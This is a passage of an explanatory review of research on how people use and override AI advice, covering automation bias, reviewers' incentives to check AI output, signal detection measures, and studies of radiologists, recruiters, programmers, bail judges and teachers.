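| What double-counting should do | Share of cases | Change in distance from the experts' verdict (0 to 1 scale) |
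|---|---|---|
| Leave the advice helpful | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Help or harm | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Push in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

A negative number is an improvement. The three changes almost cancel out when weighted by their shares, so average performance could stay flat even though the advice is useful. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can unlearn these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone.

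This is strong evidence that advice from a good AI can fail to help experts, because the researchers randomly varied who saw it and for which patients. The explanation is less secure, because the researchers hadn't registered the comparison of models in advance and other rules of thumb might produce similar numbers. They did rule out one such rule, which was to report the higher of the two probabilities. Radiologists who followed it would never have lowered their estimates, but on average the radiologists lowered them when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

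The average result also depends on which findings are included. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed the same 227 radiologists on 15 findings and found that accuracy rose slightly, from 90.09% without the AI to 90.61% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more. This makes sense, since people who misjudge their own reliability will give their evidence the wrong weight. However, the pattern was statistically uncertain when Martin used a more detailed measure of calibration.

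Experience may change how much weight people give an AI's advice. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. This could mean that they had learnt the AI was usually right, or that they had slipped into automation bias, accepting its output without adequate checking. Patient mortality didn't change. Individual radiologists still differed widely, with some rejecting half of the clots that the AI flagged and others almost none.

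### Aversion to algorithms and appreciation of them

Earlier psychology research asked whether people would rather take advice from an algorithm or a person. In a 2015 paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including mistakes, were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when it had outperformed the human forecaster. They called this "algorithm aversion". People seemed to forgive a person's errors more easily than an algorithm's.

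Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite in 2019 and called it "algorithm appreciation". In their experiments, people making numerical estimates moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

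These findings conflict less than their names suggest, because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen the algorithm fail, while Logg and colleagues' participants generally hadn't. Neither finding measures under-response, since a person can trust an algorithm more than she trusts a stranger and still give it too little weight compared with her own opinion. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) notes that people tend to discount advice in general, and that recent evidence shows they use advice from artificial and human advisers about equally.

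Whether people prefer AI to a human also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pools more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. As MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* explains, people preferred AI when it seemed more capable than a human and the task didn't seem to need personal treatment. If either condition failed, they preferred the human. So they favoured AI for forecasting a product's sales but were reluctant to use it to diagnose skin cancer, where it does at least as well as people but patients want attention to their own case. People can also disagree about the same tool, because a recruiter may regard ranking CVs as impersonal while an applicant may not.

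Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on consumers' responses to AI and found a slight aversion on average across all settings, with a mean effect of −0.21, which is small by the usual convention. They argue that this aversion is changing quickly and often comes from how researchers study it. They also found that it varied with the name researchers gave the AI.

People can like a conversational language model's advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants talked to a language model or another person, or got no advice, before deciding how much to donate. They rated the model's advice more highly than the human advice, but donations didn't differ between the three conditions. By contrast, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice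 on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. These self-reports may be unreliable, whereas the donations were actual choices. But the human advisers had no measurable effect on donations either, so the donation experiment can't show which kind of adviser people weigh more heavily when advice does change their minds.

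## Why reviewers miss an AI's errors

People can give an AI's advice too little weight and still accept many of its wrong answers. A loan officer who overrides one recommendation in five, roughly at random, rejects about a fifth of the AI's good advice and accepts about four-fifths of its bad advice.

Researchers often call the second half of this problem automation bias, but it has several separate causes. A reviewer's attention may drift because errors are rare. She may anchor on the AI's answer, using it as the starting point for her own estimate. She may look mainly for evidence that the AI is right. Or she may decide, sensibly from her point of view, that checking isn't worth the effort. The cause matters because telling a reviewer to concentrate won't help if she is already concentrating on the wrong evidence.

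### Attention, anchoring and confirmation

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the human-factors researcher Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns operators into supervisors, while taking away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review attributed both automation complacency and automation bias to how people allocate their attention. People find it hardest to keep watching for malfunctions when the system has worked perfectly so far. A reviewer who sees 50 outputs a day from an AI with a 2% error rate will see about one error a day, and if she misses it, she usually won't find out.

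Anchoring can affect someone who is paying full attention. It is hard to identify because a reviewer *should* move towards the AI's answer if it contains information she lacks. One test is to vary only whether she sees the AI's suggestion before or after studying the case, since an ideal reasoner would reach the same conclusion either way. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. The effect appeared in experienced clinicians as well as lay people. More deference isn't necessarily worse, since the suggestion may be correct, but the dependence on order shows that something besides the information was affecting them.

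A reviewer may also spend a long time checking an answer but look only for evidence that supports it. In one of two experiments in *Confirmation bias*, people read long answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and could then research them online. One group also had the model's guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Giving reviewers more time to check may therefore make them more confident in a wrong answer.

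The other experiment tried a remedy on questions that the model got right 75% of the time and that most participants lacked the knowledge to answer. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. This may be because a good argument for the wrong answer also misleads people when the model is right. Since the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, a three-point fall in accuracy on the questions it got right would cancel a nine-point gain on those it got wrong. The procedure is more attractive where missing an error is much worse than rejecting a correct answer.

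### When it pays a reviewer not to check

The remaining cause doesn't require any bias. A reviewer who cares only about her own costs and benefits will check an output if

AI's error rate × chance that a check finds the error × her benefit from finding it > cost of the check.

Suppose a check finds 80% of errors, finding one is worth 50 to the reviewer, and each check takes effort equal to 1 in the same units. She checks the AI's work only when its error rate is above 1 / (0.8 × 50), or 2.5%.

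| AI's error rate | Expected benefit of a check | Does she check? | Cases that end wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 | Yes | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.0 | Yes | 1.0% |
| 3% | 1.2 | Yes | 0.6% |
| 2% | 0.8 | No | 2.0% |
| 1% | 0.4 | No | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 0.2 | No | 0.5% |

If a reviewer's checks reduce wrong outcomes from 5% to 1%, replacing the AI with one that errs 2% of the time doubles the number of wrong outcomes when the reviewer stops checking. Without those checks, the new AI would have to err less than 1% of the time to produce better results than the old AI and reviewer did.

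This reversal depends on several assumptions. The reviewer knows the error rate. All outputs look equally risky to her, so she checks either all of them or none. A check takes the same effort and works equally well however good the AI is, and it never leads her to change a right answer to a wrong one. Her benefit from catching an error also stays at 50. If it rose to 63, she would keep checking at a 2% error rate, and only 0.4% of cases would end wrong. If checking were not all-or-nothing, with some reviewers stopping at 3% and others at 1%, wrong outcomes would change gradually, and a better AI might never make them more common.

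The change can still be worthwhile when it leads to more wrong outcomes. In the example, moving from the 5% AI to the 2% AI adds one wrong outcome per 100 cases but saves 100 checks. That is worse overall only if preventing one wrong outcome is worth more than 100 checks. Preventing a missed tumour is worth far more than that, while preventing a poor film recommendation is worth far less.

Interviews offer some support for the idea that people save effort deliberately. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. The users recalled checking less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, and after the AI had repeatedly done well. Some had chosen to check less, but others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking, which sounds more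 like a lapse of attention than a decision.

In this model, displaying the AI's confidence in each output would help a reviewer because the outputs would no longer look equally risky. Suppose the AI with a 2% error rate marks a tenth of its outputs as doubtful, and these contain four-fifths of its errors. The error rate among the marked outputs is then 16%, so the reviewer checks them and ignores the rest, and 0.72% of cases end wrong instead of 2%. If the marked tenth contains only 15% of the errors, she still checks it, but 1.76% of cases end wrong. The gain depends on whether the AI is less confident when it is wrong, and Shi and colleagues found that confidence is only a moderate guide to errors. Confident errors are also less likely to be checked than if she reviewed everything.

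### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a similar model and an experiment to test it. In the model, an AI gives a recruiter a signal about whether a candidate is good. The recruiter can act on the signal or put in the effort to find out for certain. She investigates only if the signal leaves her unsure enough. A more accurate AI leaves her unsure less often, so she investigates fewer candidates. Her decisions are perfect with a useless AI, because she always investigates, and with a perfect AI, because she never needs to, but they are worse in between. The model also implies that people who underrate the AI make better decisions, because they investigate more.

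All of this assumes that investigation always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua makes this assumption to keep the mathematics simple, and notes that a more realistic version would change the shape of the curve but keep the central tension.

He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. Each recruiter had either no AI or one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and knew which. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted. More accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

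Recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application and opened more of its sections than those with the 85% AI, and they followed the AI's recommendations less often. This fits the model, but the results for accuracy are much weaker. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI, and the group with the 75% AI did better than the group with the 85% AI. However, the difference between the two AI groups was statistically significant only on a score that combined each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence in it. On the plain measure of right and wrong decisions, it could easily be due to chance.

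In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), the economist Jason Collins estimates accuracy from Dell'Acqua's published regression results, assuming the regression was linear. He puts it at 72.3% without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. The stronger AI alone would have scored 85%.

These results don't fit the paper's title well. A recruiter who was asleep, as the title suggests, would have accepted every recommendation from the stronger AI and scored 85%. Recruiters scored 74.4%, so they must have overridden it in at least a tenth of cases, and they usually made things worse when they did. In the model, investigation reveals the truth, but it could not have done so here, because recruiters working without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The experiment is fairly good evidence that people put in less effort when they have a better AI, but it gives an organisation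 no reason to buy a worse one.

Collins also points out that the instructions differed in their wording as well as the percentages. People were told that the stronger AI had been performing "very well" and had made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had been performing "well" and had made "some". The wording alone might have changed how hard people worked. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic that the differences in time and effort would.

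The advantage of the weaker AI came mostly from more experienced recruiters, who were more willing to depart from its advice. With the perfect AI, that willingness made them do worse than less experienced recruiters.

### Telling errors apart and being ready to accept them

A reviewer can miss most of an AI's errors because she can't tell right outputs from wrong ones, or because she can tell them apart but demands strong evidence before overriding the AI. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out a signal from noise, provides separate measures of these two causes.

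Let H be the share of the AI's wrong outputs that a reviewer overrides, and F the share of its right outputs that she overrides. Then

sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity is her ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion is how much evidence she needs before she overrides, so a higher c means that she is readier to accept the AI's output.

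The table below shows one reviewer, with a d′ of 2, at three criteria. The AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. Each decision is yes or no, so overriding it reverses it.

| Criterion c | Errors caught | Errors missed | Right answers spoiled | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (suspicious) | 42 | 8 | 151 | 159 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 22 | 47 |
| 2 (accepting) | 8 | 42 | 1 | 43 |

The accepting reviewer misses 42 of the 50 errors but still ends with the fewest wrong decisions, because there are 19 right outputs for every wrong one. If each missed error did ten times as much harm as a spoiled answer, the order would be reversed. Total harm would be 231 units under the suspicious criterion, 272 under the middle one and 421 under the accepting one. The best criterion therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A reviewer with higher sensitivity can catch more errors without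 spoiling more right answers.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to compare designs for an AI's interface. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of which were chosen to mislead them. The AI was 70% accurate. One group had no help. The others got a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation and cues about uncertainty, a recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives, or tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation.

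Overall accuracy and sensitivity didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion (c) did. A hit meant spotting a theme that was present, so c measured how much evidence people needed before they said "present", and only indirectly how ready they were to accept the AI's output. Compared with the group that had no help, c was 0.19 lower for people given only a recommendation, 0.21 lower for those given a recommendation and exploration tools, and 0.34 lower for those given a recommendation, explanation and uncertainty cues. It didn't differ significantly for people given only exploration tools, who were also the slowest, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision against 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

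Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias because a comparison of accuracy would not reveal it. In a criminal investigation, needing less evidence for a match means more false accusations. But people without help were very cautious, at about 1.16 on a scale where zero is neutral, so the AI moved them towards neutral. Some of the shift may also have come from following an AI that gave the answer "present" more often than they would have. Whether the shift did harm depends on how serious the errors are. Participants who knew more about this kind of task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge didn't predict their criterion.

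These results are discouraging for explanations, which designers often add to help reviewers spot errors. The group that saw an explanation had the largest shift but no significant gain in sensitivity. However, that group also saw the uncertainty cues, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. According to Columbia DBMI, physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw a language model's explanation before judging the case. The same article gives some evidence in favour of explanations, because physicians tended to use them to check their own thinking, whereas lay people were more likely to adopt them as their own. An explanation is probably most useful to someone who already has a view to compare it with.

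### Physicians with a failing AI

If that is right, reviewers should do better when they judge a case before seeing the AI's output. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think for themselves. A 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested human oversight of an AI that was breaking down. Their 48 participants were 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the AI's help. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its recommendations to be right in 90% of the first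 ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation first. The other half classified the recording and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

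With the AI's help, participants scored 81.5% in the first of four blocks, below the AI's own 90%, and 58.3% in the last. From the second block on, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than the unaided answers that the judge-first group gave before seeing the AI's recommendations. The accuracy of those unaided answers didn't fall significantly across the blocks. So participants overrode too many good recommendations at the start and accepted too many bad ones later.

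The last block shows how little the participants had understood about the AI's reliability. The AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who had noticed could have reversed every recommendation and scored 100%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said so.

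Ten cases gave participants little chance to notice a decline in the AI's performance. A physician who disagrees with the AI may be the one who is wrong, and many participants seem to have concluded that they were. In the judge-first group, participants' confidence in their unaided answers fell across the blocks although their accuracy didn't, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. If so, that is a reason not to display a fixed accuracy figure, which stays the same when the system fails.

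Judging first didn't help overall. In the last block, the judge-first group scored 52.1% and the group that saw the AI first scored 64.6%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This difference may not mean much, because it rests on ten cases in which the sound and picture also didn't match. Eight people in the judge-first group noticed the decline when asked, compared with ten in the other group.

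A reviewer who answers before seeing the AI's answer can tell when the two disagree, but not which is right. Answering first can also make her cling to her own view, as people usually did in the age-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues. Whatever she does next, her first answer is useful as a record of what she would have decided without the AI. Schlicker and colleagues needed such answers to find out that the failing AI was making people less accurate than they were unaided.

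The study took place in a laboratory, with no patient to examine, and the AI's performance declined much faster than it usually would in a hospital. Slower or patchier failures could be harder to spot, though a physician could also compare the AI's output with other information about the patient.

### Silent defects in computer code

Someone reviewing a classification checks one answer, while someone supervising an AI agent checks a piece of work that looks finished and that they may not have followed. In the main experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people who could program in Python each completed six tasks with an AI coding agent, which wrote and edited the code itself. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automated tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect, which the tests didn't catch. Participants were warned in the instructions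 that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The researchers traced how far they got:

| Stage | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
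| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two without first making a targeted check. Nearly everyone did some checking, and the largest loss came from checks that were too general. In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code, which looks like verification but may involve no independent thought about what might be wrong. In five tasks, people saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

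Participants were usually confident in the code even when they had failed to fix the defect. In 34 of the 43 such tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Success rose with programming skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, but was unrelated to experience with AI agents. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they didn't, but this doesn't prove that slower checking works, because finding and repairing a defect takes time. Saving effort also played some part. One participant said he would check more in a high-stakes task, but these had felt low-stakes.

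The experiment is also relevant to seeded errors, which are known mistakes that an organisation mixes in with an AI's outputs to keep reviewers alert. In the effort model, seeded errors can reverse the harm that occurs when a better AI leads the reviewer to stop checking. If the AI errs 2% of the time and the organisation adds enough seeded errors to bring the total to 3%, the reviewer starts checking again. She then misses genuine errors in about 0.4% of cases instead of 2%, and the organisation can remove any seeded errors she misses because it knows where they are. This works only if she gains as much from catching a seeded error as a real one, and she has to spend effort checking every case.

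The evidence from the coding tasks is indirect, because the defects that made tests fail were there for comparison, not as a training method. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If the difference is real, the effect of a visible failure wears off after one task with correct code, and seeded errors would have to be frequent. But only six people had a correct task in between, and the overall success rate was about the same whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure (39% and 40%).

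Feedback looks more promising. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they got better at recognising defects and seem to have targeted their checks better. Practice could explain some of the improvement. Showing reviewers which seeded errors they missed might help in the same way.

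Seeded errors would also have to be as hard to find as the AI's real errors. Participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the refund task and 8% of those in another task. A manager who seeded errors like those in the refund task would conclude that the reviewers were catching most mistakes, even if the AI's own errors were mostly like those in the other task.

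## When people override an AI: evidence from courts, hiring, lending and schools

Overrides raise accuracy if the person is right more often than the AI on the cases she overrides. Her accuracy on the other cases doesn't matter, because the AI's answer stands there. In a yes-or-no decision, one of the two must be right whenever they disagree, so more than half of her overrides must be right to raise accuracy. This is the earlier condition on h and f, applied only to the overridden cases.

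A reviewer can be good at spotting an AI's mistakes and still lower accuracy by overriding it. Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time. A reviewer who overrides it at random will be right in 15% of her overrides. One who is right in 40% of them is doing much better than chance, but accuracy would be higher if she left every recommendation alone. Her overrides may still be worthwhile if the errors she corrects are more serious than the ones she introduces.

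Reviewers occasionally improve on a crude AI's decisions because they weigh the same facts better. More often they need information the AI lacks, and its benefit has to outweigh the harm from the noise and bias that come with it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice, gives a gang tattoo and an expression of remorse as examples of facts that a judge may see but an algorithm doesn't. The judge is also exposed to noise, such as her own fatigue or a defendant's manner in court, and she can't always tell it from useful information.

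Suppose the private facts about a defendant typically move his true risk 5 percentage points up or down from the AI's estimate, while the judge's reading of those facts is typically off by 10 points. The AI's estimate leaves out the private facts, so its average squared error is 5², or 25. If the judge adjusts that estimate by the full amount of her reading, her average squared error is 10², or 100. If she adjusts it by only a fifth of her reading, her error is 20, slightly lower than the AI's. (The best fraction is the variance of the private facts divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise, here 25/125.) Noisy private information can therefore improve the estimate, but only if the judge discounts it heavily. A bail judge can't partly detain someone, but she can override the AI only when her reading is very strong.

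### Outcomes that nobody sees

Courts lack some of the data this test needs. If the AI recommends release and the judge jails the defendant anyway, nobody finds out whether he would have come to court and stayed out of trouble. Lenders and employers have the same problem with the applicants they turn away. When a judge releases someone the AI would have jailed, researchers can observe the outcome and score the override directly.

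Comparing judges with an algorithm using only released defendants is misleading. If judges jail the riskier members of a group that the algorithm would release, the remaining members look safer than the whole group would have been, which makes the algorithm look better than it is. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested two extreme assumptions on bail data, first that no jailed defendant would have misbehaved if released and then that all of them would have. Across these assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

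Random assignment of judges helps estimate what would have happened if an algorithm had made the release decisions. Many courts assign cases by rota, so different judges see similar defendants. Suppose an algorithm would release every defendant whose risk score falls below some cut-off. In an invented example, a strict judge releases 80% of these defendants, and 12% of those released get into trouble. A lenient judge releases 90%, and 14% of those released get into trouble. If the trend continued, releasing all of them, as the algorithm would, would produce a rate of 16%. This estimate assumes that the trend holds for the last tenth, whom neither judge released. If they were far more dangerous than the trend implies, the estimate would understate the algorithm's misconduct rate. The assumption is safer when some judges release nearly everyone.

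Researchers can also randomise whether the judge sees the algorithm's recommendation in each case. Any systematic difference in outcomes between the two groups of cases is then due to seeing the recommendation. This doesn't show how the algorithm would have done alone, because the judge still made every decision.

### Bail judges who override

US bail judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used an algorithm to simulate these decisions and concluded that it could substantially outperform judges working alone. Angelova and colleagues studied what happens when judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it.

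The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a written report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation. The report also included facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges and any warnings from a court officer about mental illness or threats to a victim. Judges generally decided from this report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The report therefore contains most of what the judge knew, which is convenient for research.

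The algorithm recommended jail in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations. They jailed 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those it would have jailed. The recommendations still influenced judges, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to jail.

Some of these overrides reflect a judge's values rather than her predictions of risk. A judge may agree with the algorithm about how risky a defendant is and still release him because she is more reluctant to jail people before trial. She will then see more misconduct than a strict judge because she releases riskier people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. At that rate, a judge's overrides reduce misconduct only if the people she jails are riskier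 than the people she releases in their place. Suppose a judge and the algorithm would each release 800 of 1,000 defendants, but she jails 60 whom it would release and releases 60 whom it would jail. If the first 60 have a 20% risk of misconduct and the second 60 have a 30% risk, her overrides add six cases of misconduct.

On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, including nearly 70% who would have done better by choosing at random and roughly 20% who had some skill in picking cases but not enough to beat the algorithm. The other 10% beat it. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the journal version of the paper and add that the judges who beat the algorithm also made fairer decisions than it did.

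The successful judges overrode the algorithm at least as often as the others, and in observably similar cases. To find out what they did differently, the researchers built a second model that predicted the judges' release decisions from the facts the algorithm had. The successful judges did better than this model, so whatever they added to those facts was useful. The others did worse than the model, which suggests that their additions were mostly noise.

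Some of the noise is visible in the records. The less successful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the officer's warnings, which predict more. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they jailed more unrelated low-risk defendants, and misconduct didn't detectably change. In a survey, they attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the successful judges attached more to mental health, substance abuse and money. The successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but the two groups had similar years of experience.

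Angelova and colleagues can estimate roughly how many judges beat the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify reliably which ones. The data therefore can't support a policy of letting the best 10% override and binding everyone else to the algorithm. A judge in this sample heard about 610 cases on average and made about 110 overrides. In somewhat more than half of those overrides, the judge jailed the defendant, so the outcome is missing.

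The finding also depends on having a single measurable goal. The law in this city required bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges might still have cared more about violence than about missed court dates, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only arrests for violent crime or weighted each kind of misconduct by its social cost. In sentencing, where judges may lawfully consider several aims, a departure from a risk score could be wise even if it led to more reoffending. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, since they depend on where police look as well as on what people do.

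Override rates alone reveal little about why people accept or reject an AI's recommendations. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that staff in Catalonia who use a tool to predict prisoners' risk of reoffending agree with it 96.8% of the time. The tool's screen has one button to confirm the assessment and another to change it, and staff don't record their own view first, so the high agreement may partly result from the design. The consequences of a mistake for the decision-maker also matter. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. She found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. She argues that a recommendation changes the consequences of certain decisions for judges, perhaps because it partly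 protects them from blame if a released defendant offends.

### A randomised trial with one judge

Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received the output of a widely used risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in randomly chosen cases and decided the others without it. Imai's team found that the tool had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. In a later analysis, Ben-Michael's team found that the tool didn't make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that the tool alone would have classified defendants less accurately than the judge did.

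The last result is the opposite of what Angelova and colleagues found for most judges. Both can be true, because the tools were different and a single judge may belong to the minority who predict better than an algorithm. Tools of this kind also leave a lot of room for improvement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools whose AUC, the ranking measure from the radiology experiment, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Most are simple scoring formulas based on a few facts such as age and criminal record. The same review concludes that, across the research on pretrial and sentencing decisions, such tools have had at most modest effects.

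*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes another weakness of a trial like this, in which the same judge alternates between cases with the tool and cases without it. If seeing the scores teaches the judge which facts matter, decisions in the comparison cases will change too, and the tool will appear to do less than it does. The tool can also appear to do more than it does, if the judge starts to rely on it and gets worse without it. Imai and colleagues tested for such carry-over and found none, but acknowledged that the test might have been too weak to detect it. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They propose starting and stopping the tool at different times for different people, which would separate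 its first effect from the effects of habit and of losing the tool.

### Hiring, retail, medicine and child welfare

Most of the evidence on commercial decisions is also unfavourable to overrides. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li reported in 2018 that managers who more often overrode the recommendations of a job test made worse hires. Managers did not receive the power to override at random, so part of the difference could be because weaker managers override more.

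Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran a field experiment at an American car-parts retailer, where merchants could override a tool that recommended which products to stock. The overrides reduced profit on average, but they did better on products whose sales were still growing, for which the tool had little sales history to learn from.

Angelova and colleagues mention two studies that suggest different conclusions about departures from medical guidelines. In one, measurable differences between patients did not justify most of doctors' departures from the guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Some of these departures may still have had good reasons, because records often lack a doctor's private information. In the other study, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients did, possibly because they know more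 about when a guideline doesn't apply.

The clearest success comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show the wrong score in some cases. In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where departing from it needed a supervisor's approval. Staff could therefore tell, to some degree, when the score didn't fit the case, though not every override can be checked, because the true outcome of a report that nobody investigates is often unknown.

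The kind of error probably explains much of the difference between these cases. The fault in Allegheny County produced scores that conflicted with what staff had heard on the phone and could read in the files, so they had strong evidence of the mistake. Merchants who handle a new product may know things about it that aren't yet in the sales data. A bail judge who overrides a correctly calculated score has less to go on, because the algorithm's errors come mostly from uncertainty about what a person will do over the next few months, and a five-minute hearing doesn't reveal much about that. People seem to be better at noticing that an AI is working from wrong or missing facts than at improving on its forecast when the facts are right.

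### Harsh grades and biased advice

Even a reviewer with everything needed to spot an error may correct only part of it, and who is harmed depends on which errors remain. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct, so the right grade was easy to work out. For half of the teachers it was 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. For the others it was 2, so the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers also randomized whether the suggestion appeared to come from a colleague or from an AI. The teachers then gave their own grade.

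| Suggested grade | Right grade | Average error when the label said "colleague" | Average error when the label said "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The study's term for the error is "fairness gap", but it measures only the distance from the right grade and doesn't compare groups of students. When the suggestion was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger if the suggestion was labelled as AI, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

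Most of the teachers' failure to correct the suggested grades was unrelated to AI. When the suggestion came from a colleague, teachers still ended up 1.38 points away from a grade they could have read off the page, and the AI label added only 0.2 or 0.3 points. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people anchor on any suggested grade than that they defer to machines in particular.

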